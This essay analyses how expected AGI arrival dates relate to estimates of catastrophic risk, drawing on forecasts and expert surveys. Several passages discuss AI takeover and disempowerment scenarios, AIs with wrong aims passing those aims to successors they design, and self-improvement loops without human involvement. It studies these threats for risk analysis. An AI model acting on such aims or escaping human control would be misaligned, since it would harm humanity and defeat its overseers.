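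Another comment on the essay compares two imaginary worlds in an attempt to settle the matter. In one, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and humanity's chance of survival is 1% if they hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the other, the overhang matters a great deal, and accelerating raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with accelerating and 3% with holding back. The arithmetic is right, but almost all of the benefit comes from the guess that accelerating makes survival ten times likelier in the second world, which is what people disagree about.

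Bostrom often recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly, even though a later AGI is less dangerous in his model for a pause of any given length, because safety research keeps reducing the risk. He weighs that benefit of waiting against the deaths that occur in the meantime, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure aging. His simplest calculation compares an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to about 1,400 with it. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, average life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97%. He counts only people alive now, so the calculation leaves out the loss of future generations.

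### Why AGI is late matters as well as how late

Altman expects a late AGI to bring a fast takeoff because chips will have accumulated. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes a 2045 scenario in which takeoff is probably slower than it would be after an early AGI. People who work on AI safety also have 20 more years to understand the problem and gather resources, though China is as likely as the United States to lead. Both forecasts may be right, depending on why AGI is late. If it is late because it is hard to build, developers will have been using every chip they could get, so there may be no surplus. But if it is late because of a ban, a surplus may have built up.

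Kokotajlo ran into this problem when he answered Lifland's questions in 2022. He had often said that things would probably turn out all right if Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who expected AGI later than he did, was right about timelines. But when he estimated the risk assuming that AGI arrived in 2042, his estimate was higher than he expected. He realized that assuming a late arrival is different from assuming that Cotra is right, because he expected AGI soon and a late arrival would suggest to him that something strange had happened. His example was a frightening accident in 2025, followed by a ban that worked for 15 years, until North Korea built AGI. By then AGI would be cheaper to build, the overhang would be larger, and takeoff would be faster.

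Two forecasters can therefore agree about every kind of world and still disagree about a date. Suppose both put the risk at 30% if AGI is late because it was hard to build and at 80% if it is late because a ban held for years and then failed. One, who expected AGI soon, thinks a 2042 arrival would have a 60% chance of being due to a failed ban. The other expected it around 2042 all along and puts that chance at 10%. Their estimates of the risk, given AGI in 2042, are

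(0.40 × 30%) + (0.60 × 80%) = 60%

(0.90 × 30%) + (0.10 × 80%) = 35%

Putting one forecaster's dates and another's risk estimates into the same formula would be a mistake. Someone who uses Cotra's dates with Kokotajlo's risk estimate for 2042 combines Cotra's belief that AGI is hard to build with Kokotajlo's suspicion that a late arrival means a failed ban. Survey estimates of risk under fast and slow progress are ambiguous in the same way, since each respondent has to guess why progress was fast or slow.

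The same problem affects the 19-point move in Lifland's table, which kept the risk in each period fixed. If a forecaster made that move because they now thought a long ban was unlikely, fewer of the remaining worlds after 2060 would involve a failed ban, so the 45% should probably fall too. Kokotajlo was fairly confident that an early AGI would be very dangerous but had little confidence in any of his numbers for a late one.

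### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The risk can also change the date, because people who fear a catastrophe may delay AI. In July 2026, Axios reported that the AI Futures Project wanted the world to put off superintelligence until 2040. That month, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would take over all AI research by the end of 2028. The 2040 date comes from a plan he hopes governments will adopt, and is not when he expects superintelligence to arrive. Under the plan, the United States and China would hold AI at about the level of top human experts from the mid-2030s. They would hold it there for longer than planned if nobody had worked out how to make it safe.

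The plan includes a precaution against the kind of failed ban Kokotajlo imagined in 2022. He thinks that if countries stopped just short of AI that improves itself and the deal later collapsed, they might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. So if the deal collapses, he wants them to destroy the data centers built since it began.

A forecaster has to decide whether to allow for deliberate efforts to slow AI development. In an appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters admit that their published documents implied they had allowed for such slowdowns, though they had given this little thought and some of them had assumed the opposite. Since August 2026, they have forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 for the Automated Coder and Lifland's of January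 2030 both depend on that assumption.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also call for the whole industry to pause, because companies are not on track to give such a system the right aims. The forecast is consistent with this call because it assumes that no such pause happens. If governments brought about this pause and 2027 passed without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast wouldn't be wrong.

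However, such a condition makes it harder to tell whether a forecast was right. Harms lists events that could slow AI down, including tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan and new regulation. Regulation meant to slow AI is deliberate, but a war would delay AI without anyone deciding to. A forecaster who rules out only deliberate slowdowns should count a delay caused by war as a miss.

The formula for total risk uses the chance that AGI actually arrives in each period, so these dates also need adjusting before they go into it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date. The adjusted chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 0.75 × 60% = 45%, and the other 15 percentage points move to later periods. Their effect on total risk depends on how well people manage the delay. Suppose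 the risk is 60% for arrivals by 2028. If the risk falls to 15% after a careful international slowdown, as Kokotajlo estimates for his own plan, the move lowers total risk by 6.75 percentage points. If a ban fails and the risk is 80% instead, total risk rises by 3 percentage points.

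## Do people who expect advanced AI sooner expect it to go worse?

Lifland's table shows how a date can affect one person's estimate of the risk. In surveys, people who give earlier dates have only a weak tendency to give higher estimates of the risk. But when experts compare a world of fast AI progress with one of slow progress, they rate the fast one as several times more dangerous. Yet when AI researchers as a group brought their dates forward by 13 years, their typical estimate of the risk stayed the same.

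### Early dates and high risks in the same person

The most direct evidence comes from people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of efforts to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. In February 2026, 59 of them estimated both when AGI would arrive and how large the risk was, and agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The median respondent gave even odds that AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, would arrive by 2033. Estimates of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

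The correlation between the dates and the risks was −0.25, so later dates tended to go with lower risks. A correlation of 0 would mean there was no linear trend, and −1 would mean that the risks fell in a straight line as the dates got later. Differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risks (the square of −0.25).

It is easier to see how weak this is in percentage points. The standard deviation of the risk estimates, which measures how far they spread around their mean, was 24.2 points. On the straight line that best fits the data, someone whose date is one standard deviation later than average (about four years, judging by the spread of the dates) gives a risk about 0.25 × 24.2 = 6 points lower. But the actual answers are scattered around that line with a standard deviation of

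√(1 − 0.25²) × 24.2 = 23.4 points

which is hardly less than 24.2. Knowing that an attendee expects AGI in 2029 therefore tells you almost nothing about whether their p(doom) is 10% or 70%.

A correlation this small could also be partly due to chance. If the 59 respondents were a random sample of a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's correlation would run from about −0.48 to just above zero.

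Some of the correlation may arise because the question had a deadline of 2100 and did not tell respondents to assume that AGI arrives. Suppose two attendees both think AGI has a 35% chance of ending in catastrophe, whenever it comes. One expects it early and is 95% sure that AGI and its consequences will come before 2100. The other expects it later and is only 80% sure. Their answers would be 33% and 28%, a gap nearly as large as the 6 points above, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI is.

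The wording of the questions may also have hidden some of the connection, since people's answers correlate less than their beliefs do when they interpret the questions differently. Some respondents did not count disempowerment as a bad outcome if human values survived it, and one put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Others said they would have given earlier dates if the definition of AGI had left out physical work.

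### Who was missing from the summit

The summit attracted people who already took these risks seriously, which affects the correlation as well as the averages. Half of the dates they gave fell between 2031 and 2036, and a correlation usually shrinks when everyone in the sample is similar. For example, height predicts little about who scores most among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

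Including the people missing from the summit could strengthen or weaken the correlation. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away and will probably be harmless has little reason to attend a summit on human extinction, and adding such people would strengthen the link between late dates and low risks. But the summit may also have had too few people who expect AGI within a few years and look forward to it, which would make the link look stronger than it is. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the correlation of −0.25 can't be applied to AI researchers in general, let alone to the public.

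One critic also objected that the organizers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and given them the same memos to read. The organizers agreed that this could have some effect, but replied that many attendees had thought about these questions long before attending.

### Comparing groups instead of individuals

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a more varied sample of 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for two of the statements.

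| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers were much less likely than the others to dismiss AGI as distant or to call the risks overstated. This suggests that early dates and high risks go together, but safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. People also choose to work on AI safety partly because they think AI is both near and dangerous, so the comparison is better evidence of who enters the field than of whether one belief leads to the other. The pattern is reversed between industry and academia, with people in industry slightly less likely than academics to call AGI too distant to worry about but more likely to call the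 risks overstated.

The first statement is also a poor measure of when people expect AGI, because it combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry. Two people who both expect AGI in 2045 could easily disagree about the statement.

Field also reports a strong link between "timelines" and concern about risk, but the survey question behind these timelines was when people *should* build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Respondents who wanted it soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4), while those who wanted it never built disagreed (1.8). It is unsurprising that people who think AI is easy to control want it sooner. Someone can expect AGI in 2028 and still wish it would never come, as several of the forecasters in earlier sections do.

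In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest. Their median probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. But when respondents were told to assume HLMI would exist, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run effect was 5% for those educated in Asia and for those educated in North America. The median for an "extremely good" effect was 15% for the Asia-educated group and 10% for the North America-educated group.

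Perhaps respondents educated in Asia think HLMI is more likely to arrive but no more dangerous. Medians can't show whether this is true, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a small difference in belief can move a median from one to the other. A difference between regions also doesn't show that, within each region, the people who expect HLMI sooner are the ones who think it is riskier.

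These respondents may slightly distort the survey's overall results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, notes that people educated in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to take part. She concludes that a perfectly representative survey would produce earlier forecasts and higher risk estimates. Grace also checked the common suspicion that worried people had inflated the risk figures by being more likely to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median risk estimate as everyone else, 5%.

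A forecast's deadline can make a disagreement about outcomes look larger than it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The "concerned" participants, all AI experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The wider definition explains some of the narrowing, since a skeptic may think misery more likely than extinction. Still, the smaller gap suggests that many of the skeptics expect serious trouble from AI eventually and mainly doubt that it will come this century.

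### What experts expect from fast and slow progress

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking each forecaster about two different worlds. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. The panel has 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer. Participants forecast verifiable events and explain their reasoning in writing.

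In the panel's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates were as follows.

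| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

These experts think rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress, and both optimists and pessimists said this is because it leaves less time to adapt. They also expect rapid progress to worsen milder harms, such as cybercrime. The median forecast for the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow.

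However, the two scenarios differ in more than timing. The rapid scenario has extremely capable AI in 2030, while the slow one has much weaker AI in 2030 and leaves open what happens afterward. The difference between the forecasts for 2030 therefore combines the effect of having extremely capable AI with any effect of getting it early. Nearly anyone who thinks powerful AI could cause a catastrophe would give the rapid scenario a higher risk, even if they thought a later arrival would be exactly as dangerous.

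The forecasts for 2100 say more about timing, because they leave seventy years for AI in the slow world to catch up. Suppose the date made no difference, so that AI as good as the best humans carried a 10% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrived, and weaker AI carried none. A risk of 2% after slow progress would then mean that such AI had only a

2% / 10% = 20%

chance of arriving in time to cause a catastrophe by 2100. That would be a remarkably low figure, given that the respondents to AI Impacts put even odds on HLMI by 2047. If the LEAP experts' dates are anything like theirs, some of the gap must come from a belief that a later arrival is safer. The calculation is rough, because it treats the medians as though one person had given them all. A panelist may also take slow progress up to 2030 as a sign that AI is very hard to build, which would push the expected dates much later.

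Combining the two columns into an overall risk requires a probability for each scenario, and the panel's best-known figures on the scenarios aren't probabilities. In an earlier wave, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, with the rest going to a moderate scenario. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its wording after readers objected.

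The median also doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed. Across their early questions, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the ninth wave, panelists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

LEAP's comparisons of experts with other groups are less consistent. The public expected less AI progress than experts did on about 71% of the questions that the institute compared in the first three waves, and it also expected less harm. In the ninth wave, the public gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. Superforecasters also expect slightly less progress than experts where the two groups differ, but they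 gave the event a 70% chance, the highest of the three groups.

### Do researchers want AI to slow down?

People who think speed makes AI more dangerous might prefer slower progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The researchers were almost evenly divided between slower progress (about 35%) and faster progress (38%), while 27% preferred the current speed. More chose "much faster" (16%) than "much slower" (5%).

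More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers' views may have changed, since AI was far more capable by then, but the survey questions differ too much to measure any change. For example, a researcher might support slowing frontier AI and still feel most optimistic about a world in which AI progresses quickly in medicine.

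Neither question measures beliefs about risk alone. The LEAP question was only about catastrophe, but a researcher choosing an ideal speed also has to consider the benefits. Someone could believe that faster progress doubles the chance of disaster and still prefer it because it would bring cures sooner, as in Bostrom's calculation.

### When a whole profession changes its dates

AI Impacts has asked researchers nearly identical questions for years, so we can see whether their estimates of risk change along with their predicted dates for advanced AI. It ran another survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The best comparison is therefore between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The predicted dates moved sharply between them, and ChatGPT came out in the same period.

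| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of HLMI by | 2060 | 2047 |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI: median | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI: mean | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control: median | 10% | 10% |
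| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median probabilities of good and bad outcomes didn't change. The only large change in the mean probabilities was for an "extremely bad" effect, which fell from 14% to 9%. The share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability of an "extremely good" effect also fell slightly, so researchers shifted toward less extreme outcomes rather than simply becoming more optimistic.

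The survey might have missed a small rise in risk. Only 149 people answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment in 2022, so that year's mean is imprecise. The change in the mean was 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +4. In Lifland's table, moving the median date about 12 years earlier raised the total risk by only 1.9 points. If most researchers thought as Lifland did in 2022, the survey was probably too small to detect the change. But it is evidence against the view that the average researcher's risk estimate jumps by ten points when the date moves a decade earlier.

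Most of the researchers who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022. AI Impacts had previously invited people who published at two leading conferences, and in 2023 it added four more publication venues. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. Even so, two separate samples can't show whether the individuals who moved their dates earlier also raised their estimates of risk.

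The events that changed researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive could also have affected their estimates of the risk in other ways. A researcher impressed by ChatGPT in late 2022 might have decided that HLMI was closer and therefore more dangerous, but also been reassured that the most capable AI so far could follow instructions in plain English, or that governments had begun to take an interest. If these effects canceled out, the researcher's risk estimate would stay the same even though they believed that an earlier date, by itself, made things worse.

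The earlier surveys don't help much, because the dates hardly moved. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2061 to 2060, and the median probability of an "extremely bad" effect was 5% in both years. LEAP could provide a better test, since it surveys the same people repeatedly and has already repeated some of its questions about timing. If it also repeats the catastrophe questions from its ninth wave, researchers can see how each panelist's risk estimate changes when their dates do.

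## Is the disagreement about outcomes really about speed after AGI?

The skeptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study seemed to disagree more about when AI would cause serious trouble than about whether it would. Ajeya Cotra thinks most disagreement about extinction is also mainly about timing. Ten years ago, people argued about whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. Now even people who worry little about extinction often expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it is already here. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that many of them expect AGI very early but expect AI to transform the physical world very late, which would be an extremely slow takeoff.

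### Years of progress per calendar year

Because people use the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely, Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and so on over the past 20 years. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all their intellectual work.

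On the fast view, AI that automates AI research improves itself at an accelerating rate and becomes unimaginably smarter than people within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, because the improvements are in software. But the AI then takes only months, weeks or days to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or working copies of human brains in computers.

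On the slow view, AI speeds up its own improvement only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. Progress is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. People outside AI companies see physical technology speed up before AI can do all of science.

Cotra thinks most skeptics expect no takeoff at all. In their view, automated science would speed up research modestly, or only keep it from stagnating. AGI might sustain 2% economic growth in the richest countries for a while longer, or raise it by half a percentage point.

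The speeds in this table are invented, and in reality they would change from year to year, but they show how far apart the three views are.

| View | Years of progress per calendar year | Time to make a century of progress | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 300 | 4 months | 150 years |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 5 years | 10 years |
| No takeoff | 1.1 | 91 years | Under 7 months |

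If takeoff is fast, a country that reaches AGI six months before its rivals could have weapons 150 years ahead of theirs and impose its will on them. If there is no takeoff, its lead hardly matters. The risk of extinction also depends on takeoff speed. An AI that can easily invent a plague, and machines to run itself on once people are gone, is far more dangerous than one that makes batteries a little better each year.

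A single forecaster can give some probability to all three views. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time from AGI to an AI that could make a century of progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, 50% that it takes less than ten, and 75% that it takes less than fifty. The remaining 25% chance, that it takes fifty years or more, is close to the skeptics' view.

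### Weak definitions of AGI make takeoff look slow

Cotra adds that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a mild version of it. This makes their takeoff look longer than it is. Suppose someone expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2040, a takeoff of 13 years. If by AGI they mean a capable office assistant, and they don't expect AI to match top experts at everything until 2037, their takeoff from that stricter milestone lasts only three years. They might agree with a very worried forecaster about everything except whether the AI of 2027 counts as AGI.

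Cotra's measure avoids some of this confusion because everyone starts from the same milestone, the automation of science. But she notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably expect that milestone later too, so asking them to imagine it in 2028 may require them to imagine a world they find unlikely.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is a good example of the combination Cotra describes. He thinks that AGI in one sense has already arrived, and that today's models could transform the economy even if nobody ever improved them, but that this would take a couple of decades.

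In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and objected to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Narayanan gave the latest version of the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. He compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution and said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

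Narayanan thinks people wrongly treat four developments as one: AI that builds its own successor, AI that thinks as people do, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none implies any other. The obstacles to transforming the economy are mostly outside the laboratory. Companies have to fit AI into their existing systems, professions have to supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and governments have to change rules that forbid some uses.

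Unreliability is another obstacle. An agent that is right 70% of the time might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it hard to use without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

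He uses software engineering to show why faster work needn't put people out of a job. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work, and the rest was deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding instantaneous but did nothing for the other two-thirds, an engineer could get at most 1.5 times as much done. Someone who expects AI to learn the other two-thirds soon will not accept that limit.

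Narayanan says even a superintelligence would face limits. Clinical trials can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. No machine could predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly. Cotra and Narayanan debated a related limit in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*: developers of products such as self-driving cars have to test them in the real world, and people may not want to be test subjects.

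Narayanan's case is weaker where it rests on what AI can't yet do. In July, he said that language models seemed nowhere close to finding the surprising connections between distant fields that great scientists find, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas. By then, AI had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. His case is stronger for steps like clinical trials, which take years however creative the AI that designed the drug.

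These limits also slow the economy more than they protect people. An AI developing a cure for a disease would have to wait for a clinical trial, but an AI spreading a disease would not. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter. They argue that AI will change jobs slowly because organizations will adopt it slowly, but they don't apply this argument to criminals and terrorists, who can do harm without waiting for organizations. In those cases, they say the outcome depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

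### The experience a superintelligence might lack

Toby Ord also expects a delay, but for a different reason. He asks people to imagine a company creating a superintelligence inside a data center. It might be like the most brilliant graduate who ever lived, with more potential than anyone else in journalism, politics or business. But a newspaper would still start that graduate in a junior job. To run Apple, the graduate would first have to understand the company's culture, earn people's trust and live through some crises.

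Some of that experience takes calendar time, because even a million copies of an AI that share what they learn can't learn from a recession that hasn't happened yet. Ord guesses that the delay between superintelligence and senior-level competence could be six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Simulations, better workplace data and an ability to learn from fewer examples could shorten it.

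Ord's views suggest that takeoff speed doesn't explain most of the disagreement about risk. He thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and his median for transformative AI is 2038, yet he wants a moratorium on superintelligence. He points out that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He also thinks a temporary burst of self-improvement would be dangerous, because a model with the wrong aims might pass them on to the successor it designs, and society might get no warning events first.

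Ord's delay may also matter less for catastrophe than for employment. An AI might need a decade to become a good chief executive but much less to become good at hacking, where it can practice against computers at any hour and see at once whether it succeeded. But taking over a country might require the kind of political experience that Ord describes.

### From automated research to superintelligence

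The best recent evidence about speed comes from inside AI companies. As Salvaggio (2026) describes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

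Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that such findings don't address the most disputed step, from the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). He was answering the AI Futures Project, which had used METR's findings in its November forecast. The project's model treats this step as more AI research, so anything that speeds up research brings both SAR and TED-AI closer. People who expect a long wait between the two usually reject this assumption. They think AI will also need data from fields outside AI research, which automated researchers may not be able to collect any faster. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, so its findings are not evidence for or against this view.

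If AI has to reach SAR before TED-AI, then the forecast has two parts:

P(TED-AI by 2028) = P(SAR by 2028) × P(TED-AI by 2028 | SAR by 2028)

Suppose METR's report leads two people to raise their probability of SAR by 2028 from 30% to 60%. If it does arrive by then, one of them thinks there is an 80% chance that TED-AI follows in time, so their forecast for TED-AI rises from 24% to 48%. The other thinks the chance is 10%, so their forecast rises from 3% to 6%. The report should make both of them expect TED-AI sooner, but it can't show whether 80% or 10% is more accurate.

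A supporter of the AI Futures Project's model could reply that SAR can, by definition, do all AI research, including finding ways to learn from less data or to train AI on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Human researchers have already extended AI to many new fields, and better researchers should be able to extend it further. This is a good reason to think the second step will follow eventually, but a weaker reason to think it will take only months. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

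Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up research as much as people inside the companies report. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff rather than go back from the latest AI to an older model. He calculates that this implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast. He suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which could explain much of its progress.

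Narayanan made a broader version of Tadepalli's point in September 2026. He warned against assuming that delegating tasks to AI leads to automating them, that automating tasks leads to faster progress, or that self-improvement leads to an explosion. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and he thinks this helps them stay in control. But he worries about AI improving itself in a closed loop without people, and he considers that a better target for regulation than superintelligence. On this point he is closer to people who fear a fast takeoff than their other disagreements suggest.

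### How much does speed explain?

The best test of Cotra's idea is the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, though its forecasts date from April and May 2023. The 22 participants, half of them concerned about AI risk and half skeptical, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually by 2030, would do most to change each group's mind. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts, so they are not typical of AI experts in general.

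By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly converged. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophes included extinction and any collapse of the population or the economy that lasts at least a million years.

The two groups agreed closely about when powerful AI would exist. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. This is very similar to the pattern Cotra describes.

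A rough calculation shows how much of the gap in risk these dates could explain. Assume that each group sees the same chance of displacement every year from 2023, and that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after displacing humans. The concerned group's chance of displacement by 2100 is then

1 − 0.5^(77/22) = 91%

because 2100 is 77 years after 2023 and their median date is 22 years after it. For the skeptics, the chance is

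1 − 0.5^(77/427) = 12%

Dividing each group's risk by its chance of displacement gives the risk if displacement happens by 2100. That risk is about 22% for the concerned group (20% / 91%) and 1% for the skeptics (0.12% / 12%).

The concerned group's total risk is about 167 times the skeptics'. On these assumptions, the date of displacement accounts for a factor of about 8, and the danger after displacement accounts for the remaining factor of about 21. Speed therefore matters a lot, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

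The split is sensitive to the assumptions. If the skeptics thought displacement by 2100 had only a 0.5% chance, speed would explain almost all of the disagreement. Part of the factor of 21 may also reflect views about speed. One skeptic expected that a superintelligence would take some time to acquire the wrong aims and then a long time to try to kill everyone.

Rosenberg and colleagues found other reasons for the gap. The groups disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Skeptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the precedent of large mammals dying out on most continents after humans arrived.

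### When people agree about speed

The two groups' responses to an imaginary breakthrough show how much depends on whether developers can give AI the goals they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Participants considered what they would think if, by 2030, most people who had studied the problem carefully agreed on a solution that should work in principle. The median concerned participant would cut the risk of existential catastrophe from 25% to 2%, and the median skeptic wouldn't change their estimate at all. The breakthrough would not slow takeoff, yet it would remove more than nine-tenths of the concerned group's risk. (Some of this drop may reflect trust in the judges, since the concerned group would choose the experts who decided whether the solution counted.)

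Alexander also separates goals from speed in his forecasts. He gives a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AIs will want to eliminate humanity, assuming companies put as much effort into safety as they do now. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he would raise that to 50%. The 30-point difference comes from how companies train and test AI.

Speed doesn't explain why people who expect rapid change disagree with one another either. The future Amodei hopes for would have ten years of progress per calendar year on Cotra's measure, which is a substantial takeoff. In an interview that Tom Reed summarizes, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving thinks companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working when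 AI goes from human-level to something smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that such plans will fail.

Narayanan thinks this debate starts too late. He argues that AIs owning companies and hiring and firing people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, whatever the AIs' goals, and that people should use law and politics to prevent it. That plan needs time, so it is more plausible if AI takes decades to spread than if developers go from automated research to superintelligence in a few months.

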